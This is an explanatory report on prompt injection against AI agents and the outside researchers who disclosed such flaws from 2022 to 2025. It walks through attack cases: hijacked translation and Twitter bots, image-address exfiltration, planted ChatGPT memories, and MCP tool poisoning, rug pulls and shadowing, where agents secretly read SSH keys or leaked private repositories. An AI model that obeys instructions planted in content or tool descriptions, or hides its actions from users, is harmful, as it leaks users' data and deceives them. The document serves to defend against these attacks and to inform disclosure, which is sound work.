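# How hobbyists, independent researchers and open-source users find security flaws in AI agents

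## How an AI agent can be hijacked, and who looks for the flaws

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. Agents work with their users' files, accounts and passwords, but they also read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and comments in shared code. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, and the agent sometimes follows them instead of those from its user or developer. The user may notice nothing. This attack is usually called prompt injection.

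People outside the companies that build agents have found and published many of these flaws. An outside finder is anyone who reports a flaw and is neither an employee of the product's maker nor a tester it hired. Some are security professionals, and others are people who use the product a lot.

### The agent loop

The model in an AI agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it does everything else, and the two take turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern.

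1. The program assembles a prompt, which is the text that goes into the model. It holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests the tool that opens the inbox.
3. The program runs the tool.
4. The program adds the result, in this case the text of the emails, to the end of the prompt.
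5. The model processes the longer prompt and again produces an answer or a tool request. The cycle repeats until an answer comes.

One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from an email that enters the second prompt is still in the fortieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation by then. The prompt also contains descriptions of the agent's tools, so an attacker can hide instructions for the agent in the description of a tool it connects to. This is called tool poisoning.

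In a conventional application, the code determines what happens, and an attacker who cannot change the code must look for mistakes in it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, point out that the output of an agent's model is "itself a control signal". When the model emits a tool call, the surrounding program runs the command or sends the message. Anyone who can influence the text the model reads therefore has some influence over the computer.

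### Why instructions and data get mixed up

Developers do try to mark where each piece of text comes from. In Codex, for example, every item in a prompt has a role, and the system's and developer's instructions take priority over the user's. But the labels are just more text for the model to process, and they cannot enforce that priority. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology traces many of the security flaws in AI applications, including chatbots, search tools and agents, to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions (NIST, 2025). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

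Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack that security engineers already knew. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written website may build a query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then get the database to run it. Willison saw developers doing the same thing with language models by joining a user's text onto their own instructions.

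SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to store or look up, even if it contains a command. Willison hoped that the makers of language models would likewise offer separate inputs for instructions and other text. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

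Prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database distinguishes instructions from data, and a fix can enforce that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text). He grants that developers can train models to favour instructions over data, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. NIST calls the two flaws similar, and there is no real dispute about the cause, but David C worries that the comparison leads people to expect a patch that ends the problem. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges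 tricks into using them.

Defences stop many attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that in most cases the company knows of, attempts to steal information from a ChatGPT conversation fail because training makes the model refuse. But attackers can try again. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund together defeated every defence they were given.

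More training has not solved prompt injection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more injection attacks had made agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of test attacks may repeat the same attack many times. In June, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". OpenAI describes it as a long-term challenge, much like scams that target people.

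### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of following the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, and doesn't need to use the product. The victim is often the user, who has typed nothing unusual. Indirect injection is more serious for agents because the attacker can use someone else's access. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and tested it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat.

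Unlike hijacking, jailbreaking aims to get a model to produce material that its maker trained it to refuse, and the person typing usually wants that material.

Sources define prompt injection differently. Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, notes that OWASP's list and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the non-profit MITRE, both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term more narrowly, as a third party misleading the model, which excludes direct injection. Willison (2024) insisted on separating prompt injection from jailbreaking because developers who confuse them think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer from somebody else's model, and so ignore a flaw that could expose their own users' data.

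### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simple test for whether an agent that reads a hostile web page can leak private data. The danger arises when the agent has all three of these capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Security researchers use the term "exfiltration" for moving private data to a place an attacker can read.

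The email assistant has all three. It can read the whole inbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of it, and it can send mail. So a stranger's message might get it to forward something private while the user sees an ordinary summary. Such attacks work on real products. In one that outside researchers reported in 2025 and OpenAI has published, an email written to make ChatGPT pass on an employee's details succeeded in half of the tests.

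Removing any one of these capabilities can stop an attacker from stealing private mail. If the assistant works on a separate mailbox that holds only newsletters, a stranger can still hijack it but will find nothing worth stealing. If it handles only notes and drafts that the user wrote, an attacker cannot get instructions to it, but it can no longer do what most people want from it. Limiting it to mail from known senders is a weaker protection, because a colleague may forward a stranger's text. If the assistant can read and summarise but cannot send anything, an attacker may still make its summaries false but cannot get the mail out. That restriction has to cover more than email. Willison warns that loading an image, or showing a link that the user then clicks, can carry data out just as well.

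David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger has no right to search a user's inbox, so the assistant shouldn't be allowed to search it while reading the stranger's email.

Companies usually fix data-theft flaws in AI products by blocking the route by which data leaves. By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of these flaws, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. The makers had fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly in this way. OpenAI takes a similar approach with ChatGPT. In its account, an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. When OpenAI's software detects that information from a conversation is about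 to go to a third party, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. These fixes don't make the model any harder to manipulate, so finding another flaw only requires finding a route that is still open.

Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data, encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Each maker can secure its own tool but can't control how users combine it with others. Willison advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities.

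The trifecta covers only data theft, but an assistant that can delete mail could do harm even if it can't send data out. Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, widens the third element to include changing things as well as communicating, and the first to include sensitive systems. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session, and if it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that such an agent should have no access to any system that matters. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

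### The life of a report

Someone who finds a flaw first has to show that it is real. This takes more patience with agents than with most software, because an agent can respond differently to the same input each time. An attack that works half the time may fail when the maker's staff first try it.

The finder then reports the flaw privately, either to the maker's security team or through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws within its rules. Reporting privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline is called coordinated disclosure. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, recounts that the security community developed this practice over three decades and that many organisations have adopted the guide written by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Disclosure is more complicated when one AI flaw affects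 several companies' systems, because the finder has to coordinate with all of them.

The maker then triages the report, checking whether it is real, new and serious. A reviewer who mistakes prompt injection for jailbreaking can misjudge the report at this stage. If the maker accepts the report, engineers write a fix, and the maker may publish a security advisory, which is a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.

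A flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier that security tools use to warn users. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, reserves the identifier and publishes the record later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of software flaws in general, calls the days in between the "disclosure gap". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on facts such as how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage follows. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical.

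The process ends with publication, and the finder often publishes their own account on the same day as the advisory. Warnings can still take time to spread. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reviews advisories for its public database. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that in a comparison group of nearly 13,000 advisories for all kinds of software, GitHub had reviewed about a fifth within 24 hours of first disclosure.

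Few reports pass through every stage in this order, as some makers never answer and some flaws never get a number. Small projects may have no process to follow. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular within weeks in early 2026, drew security researchers' attention before it had a mature process for handling their reports.

### Who the outside finders are

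Hobbyists test agents in their spare time out of curiosity, and often choose ones they already use. Independent professionals do security research under their own names. A prominent one is Johann Rehberger, who publishes on the blog Embrace The Red. OpenAI's guidance on agent design cites one of his 2023 posts, and David C thanks him for discussions. Bounty hunters choose their targets by how much the programmes pay. Academics tend to study a whole class of flaws and publish the method along with the cases, as Greshake and colleagues did.

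Ordinary users are the newest group looking for flaws. Finding a flaw in conventional software usually takes some knowledge of code, but Willison (2022) observed in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that anyone who can construct a sentence in any human language is now a potential attacker or vulnerability researcher.

Many finds that people credit to "the community" come from companies with a product to sell. Invariant Labs, a start-up that sold security tools for agents, described tool poisoning. PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, demonstrated a leak of credentials and code from Google's Antigravity programming tool, in a case Willison recorded in 2025. The security team at Brave, which makes a web browser, has exposed flaws in other companies' browser agents. A commercial motive gives a firm reason to describe its find as alarming and its own kind of product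 as the answer, but it does not make the flaw any less real. Confirmation or a fix from the affected product's maker is better evidence than the finder's reputation. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security a defence that misses one attack in twenty has failed.

The categories overlap a good deal. The paper by Greshake and colleagues lists authors from a university, a public research centre and a security company. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* has three authors, two of them independent and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fogel, whom Poireault quoted as an OWASP researcher, also writes for Pillar Security. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes research on finding flaws in commercial software. That work found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, 23 of which have CVEs, and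 earned the team $203,000 in bounties from Microsoft.

This makes it hard to count who finds what. CVE records can credit a finder, but the name may not show who was paying them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* counts a flaw as a company's own find only on explicit evidence, so the company's total leaves out any internal find whose record does not identify it as one. When several people share the credit, the paper gives each an equal fraction.

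## 2022 to 2024: the discovery of prompt injection and the first data leaks

Two people outside OpenAI reported prompt injection in 2022. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, a start-up that sells AI security, told OpenAI privately. About four months later, Riley Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted about it on Twitter. There is no sign that Goodside knew of the earlier report. Both had been experimenting with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI let other developers build into their products.

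### A private report and a public one

Cefalu came across the flaw on 3 May 2022 while using GPT-3 to classify text, and emailed OpenAI the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent OpenAI more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. The next entry in Preamble's timeline is 22 September, when it made the report public.

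By then the attack was already well known. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. The attack still worked after he added longer and longer warnings to the prompt that the text might be designed to trick the model. Willison named the attack within a day, on 12 September, and showed that it could also make GPT-3 reveal the developer's prompt, which a company might regard as a trade secret.

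On 15 September people on Twitter tried the attack on a real product, a GPT-3 bot that answered tweets about remote work for the remote jobs site Remoteli.io. The text of each tweet went into the bot's prompt, so anyone could give it new instructions in a tweet that mentioned remote work. Gizmodo reported that users got the bot to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and to threaten the US president. One user got it to post its original instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as Incident 352, *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks*. The bot held no private data, so the main damage was to the site's reputation.

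Cefalu wrote in a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2022), that he had decided to publish because the flaw had been in the news all month and people had now used it in the wild. Later accounts tend to credit both finders. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Cefalu as the first to report the flaw to OpenAI and Goodside as the one who made it public.

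### What four months of secrecy achieved

Preamble followed normal security practice. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers, so only OpenAI could change the model, and publishing first would have shown everybody how to carry out the attack. Cefalu's comment suggests he knew of no real-world use before September. If OpenAI had found a fix over the summer, its customers would have been safe before most attackers had heard of the problem.

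But GPT-3 was still vulnerable when Goodside tried it, and in the meantime developers, who had not been warned, had kept pasting strangers' text into their prompts. They needed to know about the flaw as much as OpenAI did, because they could decide what to build and what to keep away from the model.

Publicity quickly drew many people to the problem, and within a week they had shown that the obvious defences were weak. Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way past it. Others suggested using a second model to detect attacks, but Marco Buono showed that an attacker could address instructions to the detector too. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs for instructions and text, and that it was also vulnerable. On 16 September Willison wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably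 beat prompt injection".

Pranksters also learned about prompt injection before some of the people building products did. According to Willison, the remoteli.io bot went live on 15 September, three days after he posted about the attack.

Publicizing this flaw seems to have done more good than reporting it privately. A private report protects users while the maker prepares a patch, but nobody knew how to patch this flaw. Publishing also did little harm, because few products built on GPT-3 could do much damage yet. The private report might have done more good if OpenAI had used the four months to warn its customers, but Preamble mentions no such warning in its account.

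### From wrong answers to stolen data

When Hackaday, a website for technology hobbyists, covered Willison's post, a reader commented that prompt injection was much less serious than SQL injection because it affected only the session of the person typing, while an SQL attack could affect everyone's data. That was a fair description of the translation demonstration, but it stopped being true once companies connected language models to the web and email.

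In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that someone other than the user could hijack an AI assistant by putting instructions in the content it read. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, they had built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools such as web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. In one test, an email contained instructions that made the assistant forward those instructions to the user's contacts, so the attack could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and the saved text hijacked it again.

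The group also tested Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions hidden in a page made it try to find out the user's real name. In one session, a researcher playing the user mentioned being a journalist. Bing Chat asked whether they wrote under a pen name, and later urged them to follow a link that contained the name they had given. The hidden instructions specified the goal but not how to persuade the user. Other pages made Bing Chat offer a fake gift card, deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or leave *The New York Times* out of its answers. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it was in a web page.

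These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates. The researchers used pages stored on their own computers to avoid planting attacks on the public web. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was much less effective in larger projects. But many of their instructions worked as first written, even with spelling mistakes.

Greshake and colleagues chose an approach between Preamble's and Goodside's. They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks, then published them with the text they had used. They considered it a "grey area" whether this was a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a language model. They argued that years of research on attacking machine learning made a clear-cut defence unlikely, while companies were adding language models to products very fast, so users and developers had more to gain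 from knowing about the danger than from waiting for a fix.

### How a picture can leak a conversation

For the name-stealing attack to work, the user had to give the name and might also have to click a link. Over the next two years, many products had a leak that required no click.

Chat products display the model's output as a formatted page, which can include images stored elsewhere on the web. To show an image, the user's browser or app requests it from the address in the output. That address can carry extra text, and whoever runs the server can see all of it. If an attacker's instructions get the model to put part of a conversation into the address of an image on their server, the browser or app sends that text to the attacker when it tries to display the reply. The image itself can be invisible. The attacker then has a way to send data out, which is the third part of the lethal trifecta,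 even when the model has no tool for sending anything.

Roman Samoilenko found this leak in ChatGPT in late March 2023. According to Willison's notes on prompt injection, Samoilenko's version relied on a user copying text from the attacker's website and pasting it into ChatGPT without noticing that the site had added instructions. Johann Rehberger found the same leak independently a few days later. He saw that the pasting would soon be unnecessary because OpenAI was introducing plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT read web pages and use other companies' services. ChatGPT could then read an attacker's instructions directly from a web page.

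### The same flaw at two companies

Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI on 9 April. In Bing Chat, a comment or advertisement on a web page could expose anything else on the page, including passwords, as well as the user's conversation. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. In Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, he wrote that his attacks no longer worked and that Microsoft had added a content security policy. This policy allowed the browser to load images from only a few Bing addresses.

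OpenAI at first declined to fix the leak, which could expose the history of a ChatGPT conversation. Rehberger had pointed out that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI told him after some discussion that displaying images in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* lists OpenAI's decision as "won't fix" and thanks Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier for dealing with the flaws he had reported to them.

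Zapier connects online services to each other. Its plugin let ChatGPT read a user's email, so misusing it was more serious than leaking a chat. In May 2023 Rehberger set up a web page that took control of ChatGPT when a user opened it through a browsing plugin. ChatGPT then used the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email and sent a summary to an address he controlled. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* reports that Zapier promptly changed its plugin to require users to confirm actions while logged in to Zapier. The login was needed because a hijacked ChatGPT might have clicked an ordinary confirmation link by itself.

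This protected Zapier's users, but other plugins had the same weakness. OpenAI later announced that it would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user first, but Rehberger found little sign that OpenAI was enforcing the rule. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, which lets one service act on a user's account with another. He tested a few of the 51 and found several more that a web page could misuse, in some cases to steal secrets or run code on another computer. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reported that OpenAI had removed one vulnerable plugin, but Rehberger wanted a protection in ChatGPT itself that would cover every plugin.

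### Bard, Writer and the limits of an approved list

In September 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard access to users' documents and email. Rehberger began testing it with Kai Greshake and Joseph Thacker, a hacker whose work Singh describes for the bug bounty company HackerOne. They found that a Google document could make Bard leak the user's earlier conversation through an image. An attacker could share such a document with someone who had never asked for it. Bard already had a content security policy before anyone reported the leak, but the policy only blocked images from unknown sites and allowed Google's own. One of Google's services let anyone run a small program at a Google address, and the researchers used it to collect the data.

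Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September. On 19 October he asked about it because he wanted to show it at a conference, and Google confirmed that the flaw was fixed. He could not tell exactly how, since the policy had not changed and Bard still displayed images. In Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, he guessed that Google was now filtering out addresses that contained a user's data.

Writer.com, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, had the same kind of flaw in its approved list, which included a hosting service open to the public. Greshake and PromptArmor showed that a web page with hidden text could make Writer's assistant leak a customer's private documents. They reported the flaw to Writer on 29 November 2023 with a video demonstration. On 5 December Writer replied that it was not a security issue, because real customer accounts could not reach any website. Willison publicised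 the case on 15 December, and by 18 December the leak appeared to be closed. Writer may already have been working on a fix, but the timing suggests that publicity helped after a clear private report had failed.

OpenAI also changed its mind that month and began to address the ChatGPT leak, about eight months after Rehberger reported it. The day after he successfully demonstrated the leak live on a volunteer, he noticed that ChatGPT's website had begun checking with one of OpenAI's servers whether an image address was safe before loading it. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he welcomed the change but found that he could still slowly extract small amounts of text. The iPhone app did not have the check. Willison called the fix a "half-baked solution" and would have preferred OpenAI to block images from outside sites altogether.

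In 2024, GitHub fixed the same leak in Copilot Chat by turning off images from untrusted sites. Willison (2024) listed earlier cases in ChatGPT, Bard, Writer, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM. By then the leak and its fix had been public for more than a year, but companies were still releasing products without the fix.

### Early flaws in open-source frameworks

Developers often started their agents from open-source code, and some of it let attackers run their own code as well as read conversations. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a component that solved mathematical problems by running Python code. In versions up to 0.0.131, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run any code. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry for the flaw, lists a publication date of 5 April 2023 and a severity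 score of 9.8 out of 10.

People discussed this flaw in public. The CVE record links to two GitHub threads, a Twitter post and a proposed code change, which ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) labels as the patch. Rehberger had to guess how OpenAI and Google had fixed flaws in their products, but here anyone could read how the component worked and how the developers repaired it. The drawback was that attackers could read the same threads.

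Auto-GPT was an experimental open-source agent that used GPT-4 to break a goal into steps and carry them out. In June 2023, the security company Positive Security showed in *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* that a user who asked the agent to summarise a website could end up running an attacker's code. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, but an attacker could trick the user into approving a harmful one by putting false, coloured messages on the screen or by exploiting the agent's unreliable descriptions of what it was about to do.

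Some users ran Auto-GPT in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. Positive Security found a way out of the container in versions that users had built themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-37273* covers a container escape that the project patched in version 0.4.3, which also stopped the false messages. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) covers a flaw that affected people who ran Auto-GPT directly on their computers. The agent was supposed to run Python code in a temporary container, but the code could get out. The record lists the flaw's severity as 7.5, or high.

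All of these CVEs were in ordinary code around the model, which the projects could fix. The patches limited what a hijacked agent could do to the user's computer but could not stop GPT-4 from following instructions on a web page.

### ChatGPT's memory

In February 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature that lets ChatGPT keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Greshake and colleagues had shown a year earlier that an attack could persist in the memory of their mock assistant. Rehberger found that ChatGPT had the same weakness. A shared document or an uploaded image could make it store false memories or delete existing ones. Web pages could too, though less reliably, and he thought OpenAI had quietly added some protection there. The only sign for the user was a small notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory.

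He reported this in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", a category it kept separate from security vulnerabilities. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, he objected that an outsider who could change a user's stored data had clearly breached security. OpenAI may have chosen this category because its staff saw a false memory as another kind of wrong answer, with no data leaving the account.

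In June Rehberger sent a second report, this time showing an actual data leak. OpenAI had put its image check in each app instead of on its servers, and had released the new ChatGPT apps for Mac and Android without it. In the Mac app, a single visit to a hostile web page could store instructions in ChatGPT's memory that leaked everything the user typed and every reply. The leak continued in all later conversations because ChatGPT loaded the stored instructions into each one. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on video.

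OpenAI treated this report as a vulnerability and fixed the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, in September. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) notes that OpenAI had extended the memory feature to its free and paid users at the start of that month. Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September, after the fix was out. The check reached the Mac app 17 months after he first reported the image leak.

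The fix addressed only the sending of data to an attacker. Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* warned that a website or document could still plant memories and advised users to review theirs regularly. OpenAI also improved the check on image addresses after a report in April 2025 from the security company Tenable, which published the details in *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

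Tenable had more trouble reporting a flaw in ChatGPT's memory. Its researchers had found that if a user asked ChatGPT to summarize a page on a popular website, comments on that page could plant new memories and leak existing ones. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports. A week later, Tenable was still explaining that it had found a security flaw and needed somebody to report it to. OpenAI had not released a fix when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*.

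## Spring and summer 2025: flaws in the tools that agents connect to

Most of the leaks of 2023 and 2024 began with something a chatbot read for its user, such as a web page or a shared document. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security start-up in Zurich, showed that an attacker could also attack an agent through its list of tools. The model reads that list before doing anything else, and the user sees very little of it.

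### How an agent learns which tools it has

MCP divides the work between clients and servers. A client is the program the user works in, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop or Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A server offers tools, such as one for sending email. Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that a server is usually a program people install on their own computer, not a remote machine.

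When a client connects to a server, it asks for a list of tools. In the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The client copies all of this into the model's prompt.

The model needs a tool's description to determine when to use the tool and how to fill in its inputs, so clients pass on the full text. The protocol doesn't limit a description's length or set rules about its content (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*). People need less detail to choose a tool, and clients often show them only a name or a short summary. In spring 2025, Cursor did not display descriptions at all, according to Luca Beurer-Kellner, Invariant's chief technology officer.

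### The calculator that took a private key

On 1 April 2025 Beurer-Kellner and his colleague Marc Fischer published Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term "tool poisoning". They had built a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a piece of text, and connected it to Cursor. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer, put their contents in the text input and not mention this to the user. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other services. The other was a private SSH key, which can let anyone who has it log in to the user's other computers.

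When the user asked for a simple sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent them to the tool. Cursor asked for permission to run the tool, but its dialog box shortened the inputs. Even the expanded view left out the key, so the user could not see what they were approving.

The model fetched the files itself, so the tool's code did not need to break into anything. A programmer checking the code for malicious commands could easily have missed the harmful part, which was a paragraph of English. The tool printed in Beurer-Kellner's personal write-up is written to get the public half of the key, which is safe to share, but the surrounding text mentions the private half. Leaking the settings file would have been serious in either case.

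Invariant also named two variants of the attack. In one, called a "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Clients fetch descriptions from the server, so the new text can reach the model without the user doing anything. When people told Beurer-Kellner that they would never install a malicious tool, he replied that they might install a useful one that turned malicious weeks later. Invariant compared this to a known problem with shared code libraries, where an attacker uploads a harmless package and adds harmful code in a later version.

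In "shadowing", one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. Invariant connected Cursor to a trustworthy email server and to a malicious server that offered a calculator. The calculator's description contained false instructions about sending email. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to use the calculator, because most clients put all the tool descriptions into one prompt and nothing limits each description to its own tool.

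### WhatsApp and GitHub

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) used both variants against an agent connected to a user's WhatsApp account. The user has also connected the agent to an attacker's server that supplies a fact of the day. The server offers a harmless description at first and replaces it with a malicious one the next time it starts. When the user later sends a WhatsApp message through the agent, the message goes to the attacker with the user's chat history attached.

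The agent had the user's own access to the messages, so WhatsApp's encryption did not protect them. The malicious server only supplied text, so running it in isolation would not have helped either. The user still had to approve the message, but the dialog appeared to show only a short greeting because the stolen history was out of sight to the right and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

On 9 April Invariant added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. This ordinary indirect prompt injection was harder than using a malicious server, and the researchers had to rewrite their text before it worked. They suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, partly because of how companies train them. If so, malicious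 instructions are more dangerous in a tool's description than in a message the tool returns.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, described an attack on agents connected to GitHub's official server. Many programmers have both public and private repositories (project folders) on GitHub, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant planted instructions in an issue on a demonstration account and asked Claude Opus 4, then a very recent model, to look through the open issues. Claude read the account's private repositories and put what it found into a public proposal for a code change. The leak included the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

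Every tool in this case was genuine. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described the attack as an example of the lethal trifecta, with one server supplying all three parts. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant said that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

### Reproductions and scanners

Other people could check Invariant's claims quickly because the company had published its test tools. On 5 April the blogger Earl Potters (2025), in *Model Context Protocol Tool Poisoning Attacks*, released a notebook that let readers run the attack in a web browser, with an older Claude model and made-up passwords. His test was easier than Invariant's because he wrote the client himself, it ran every tool call without asking, and the passwords were already in the prompt. The test confirmed that a model would follow a poisoned description, but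 not that a commercial product would leak the data.

Elena Cross explained the rug pull and shadowing in a post called *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*. She also listed ordinary programming mistakes in MCP servers, such as passing unchecked text to the computer's command line, which programmers have long known how to avoid. In his post of 9 April, Willison wrote that clients could prevent rug pulls by showing users the original description and warning them of any change. But he had "no idea" how to make tools universally safe for a model that also reads untrusted text.

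Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits extended the idea in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). It described a poisoned tool that stays inactive until a common phrase comes up in conversation, then has the model send the attacker everything up to that point.

Invariant also released MCP-Scan, an open-source program that checks a user's servers for poisoned descriptions. By late May it could also inspect traffic between agents and servers in real time. Small teams have built their own versions. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes one that runs every morning at the software company Workloft. It searches each description for suspicious instructions and keeps a digital fingerprint of every approved tool, so that any later change triggers an alert. It caught all 20 poisoned tools the team planted and raised no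 false alarms on 42 real tools.

Searching for suspicious wording works less well on a wider range of attacks. When Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple pattern-matching scanner, it rejected only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Comparing fingerprints is more dependable because it only requires detecting a change in the text. But as Workloft's team acknowledges, fingerprints don't protect against a tool that was malicious when the user first approved it.

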